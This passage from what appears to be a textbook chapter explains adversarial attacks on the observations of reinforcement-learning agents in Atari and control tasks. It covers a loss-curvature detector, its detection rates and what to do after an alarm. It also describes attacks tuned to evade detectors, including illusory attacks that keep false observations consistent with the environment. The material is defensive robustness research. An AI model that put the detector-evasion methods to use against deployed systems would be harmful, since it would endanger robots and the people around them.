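An agent that can't withstand every false observation may still be able to detect some. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) uses the curvature of the loss to detect altered screens. To create such a screen, an attacker searches near the original for a point where the network strongly prefers a wrong action. A successful search tends to end at the bottom of a dip in the loss for that action, where the loss can't curve steeply downwards in any direction. Steep downward curves remain around ordinary screens because training shapes the loss there only indirectly, by adjusting the weights to suit all screens at once.

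The test takes four steps:

1. Compute the loss J, which is low when the network strongly prefers its chosen action, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Move the pixels a small distance η in the direction given by the signs of the gradient.
3. Subtract the loss that a straight line would predict from the actual loss at the new point: J(o + η) − [ J(o) + ∇J · η ].
4. Raise an alarm if the result is too many standard deviations away from its average in normal play.

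Suppose the loss is 0.10 and the gradient predicts a rise to 0.15, but the actual loss is 0.12. The result is the difference, −0.03. If results in normal play average −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a screen with a result of +0.02 is five standard deviations above average and triggers an alarm. The test needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the network, so it is fast enough to run on every screen.

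The table shows the percentage of altered screens that the test detected in seven Atari games, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The second attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for a very small change that causes a wrong action. The last column shows results for a version of this attack that is also designed to keep the detector's result low.

| Game | One gradient step | Carlini and Wagner | Same attack, adapted to the detector |
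|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 99.7 | 91.0 | 65.0 |
| Road Runner | 100 | 98.8 | 84.9 |
| Alien | 100 | 94.5 | 44.5 |
| Seaquest | 99.5 | 72.3 | 38.1 |
| Boxing | 99.4 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Pong | 100 | 85.0 | 71.2 |
| Robotank | 99.9 | 71.3 | 65.7 |

Attackers who knew about the detector could avoid it more often, but their changes then caused fewer wrong actions. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore considered only settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the attack's effect. A technique that had reduced an older detector's detection rate to about 1 per cent left theirs at 86 per cent or more.

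Even the lowest detection rate, 38 per cent in *Seaquest*, is high if the attacker alters many screens. Over 100 altered screens, the detector would raise about 38 alarms, compared with one in normal play. But a single well-timed change would go undetected 62 per cent of the time. The six standard attacks in the main comparison also compute a new change for every screen. Korkmaz's earlier experiments ruined whole games with one fixed change. Because that change is not the end point of a search on each screen, the argument about dips applies to it less directly.

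### False observations that obey the rules

Many attacks are easier to detect across a sequence of observations than in a single one. If a robot pushes a cart to the right and the next reading shows the cart further left, something is wrong, even if each reading looks normal by itself. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues designed attacks that avoid such contradictions.

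A simple example of an illusory attack has one decision and two possible states, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An ordinary adversary always reports the wrong state, so the agent sees the rarer state two thirds of the time and can detect the attack after enough episodes. The illusory attack always reports the wrong state when the rarer one occurs, but only half the time when the common one occurs. The agent therefore sees each state as often as it would without an attack. Its expected return still falls from 1 to 1/6, compared with 0 under the ordinary attack.

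For longer tasks, the attacker can invent a false starting state and simulate what would happen from there. In Cartpole, the attacker could show the agent a pole leaning right when the real one leans left. The agent then pushes the cart to the right, and the false pole responds as a real one would while the real pole falls over.

Franzmeyer and colleagues measure how detectable an attack is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of observation and action sequences with and without it. If the divergence is zero, no detector that uses only those sequences can do better than guessing, however long it watches. If it is 0.1 per episode, a detector that raises false alarms in 3 per cent of normal episodes can catch at most 17 per cent of attacked ones. Small divergences add up across independent episodes, so over 50 of them the limit rises above 99 per cent.

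In tests on Cartpole, a pendulum, the Hopper and the HalfCheetah, a detector with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent caught ordinary attacks nearly every time. It rarely caught illusory attacks, which the researchers had tuned to its sensitivity. Ten people who watched videos of Cartpole and the pendulum found the ordinary attacks suspicious but flagged the illusory ones about as often as normal videos. With only ten people and two simple tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the two rates.

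Such an attack is difficult because the attacker must control the observations throughout the episode and have a good model of how the environment responds to the agent. To fool a robot with several cameras, the attacker would have to produce consistent false video from every angle as the robot moves. But if an attacker can do this, a better detector working from the same video won't help. The robot would need information the attacker doesn't control, such as readings from a touch sensor on a separate circuit. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise call for protecting the hardware and the system as a whole.

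### What to do after an alarm

An agent that receives an alarm still has to choose an action. Everett and colleagues point out that methods for certifying classifiers usually leave this problem unsolved because they only mark a decision as sensitive. Franzmeyer and colleagues score attacks on the assumption that an alarm cancels all the damage in that episode, but they acknowledge that a real system may have no such fallback.

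Stopping is a good fallback for a robot arm above an empty table, but a walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision. Going back to the last trusted reading can be just as bad, as it was for the landing spacecraft in *RoAd-RL*.

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. For example, if an attack is under way at one moment in 10,000 and the detector has the rates from the last column for Pong (71 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms), the probability of an attack after one alarm is only 0.7 per cent. At 15 decisions a second, false alarms would come about every seven seconds, so a robot that stopped each time would get little done. A second alarm on the next screen would raise the probability to 34 per cent if the detector's errors were independent. They probably aren't, because successive screens look alike,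 so one false alarm is likely to be followed by another.

As with the blurred images, even a low probability of danger can justify stopping. If an agent loses 500 points of reward by ignoring a real attack and 5 by stopping, stopping is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 1 per cent. A single alarm leaves the probability just below that threshold, but two in a row raise it well above.

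The agent can also become more cautious without stopping. Everett and colleagues suggest that CARRL could adjust ε while the agent runs. After an alarm, a larger ε would make a robot keep further away from pedestrians, and ε could shrink again if no more alarms followed. This works only if the true observation lies within the larger ε of the one the agent received. It can't help a robot whose camera shows an entirely different scene or images too blurred to identify anything.

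Handing control to a person has a similar limit. An operator who sees only the robot's own video may be fooled by an illusory attack as easily as the people in Franzmeyer and colleagues' study were. The operator needs a separate view of the robot and enough time to check that view before the robot has to move again.
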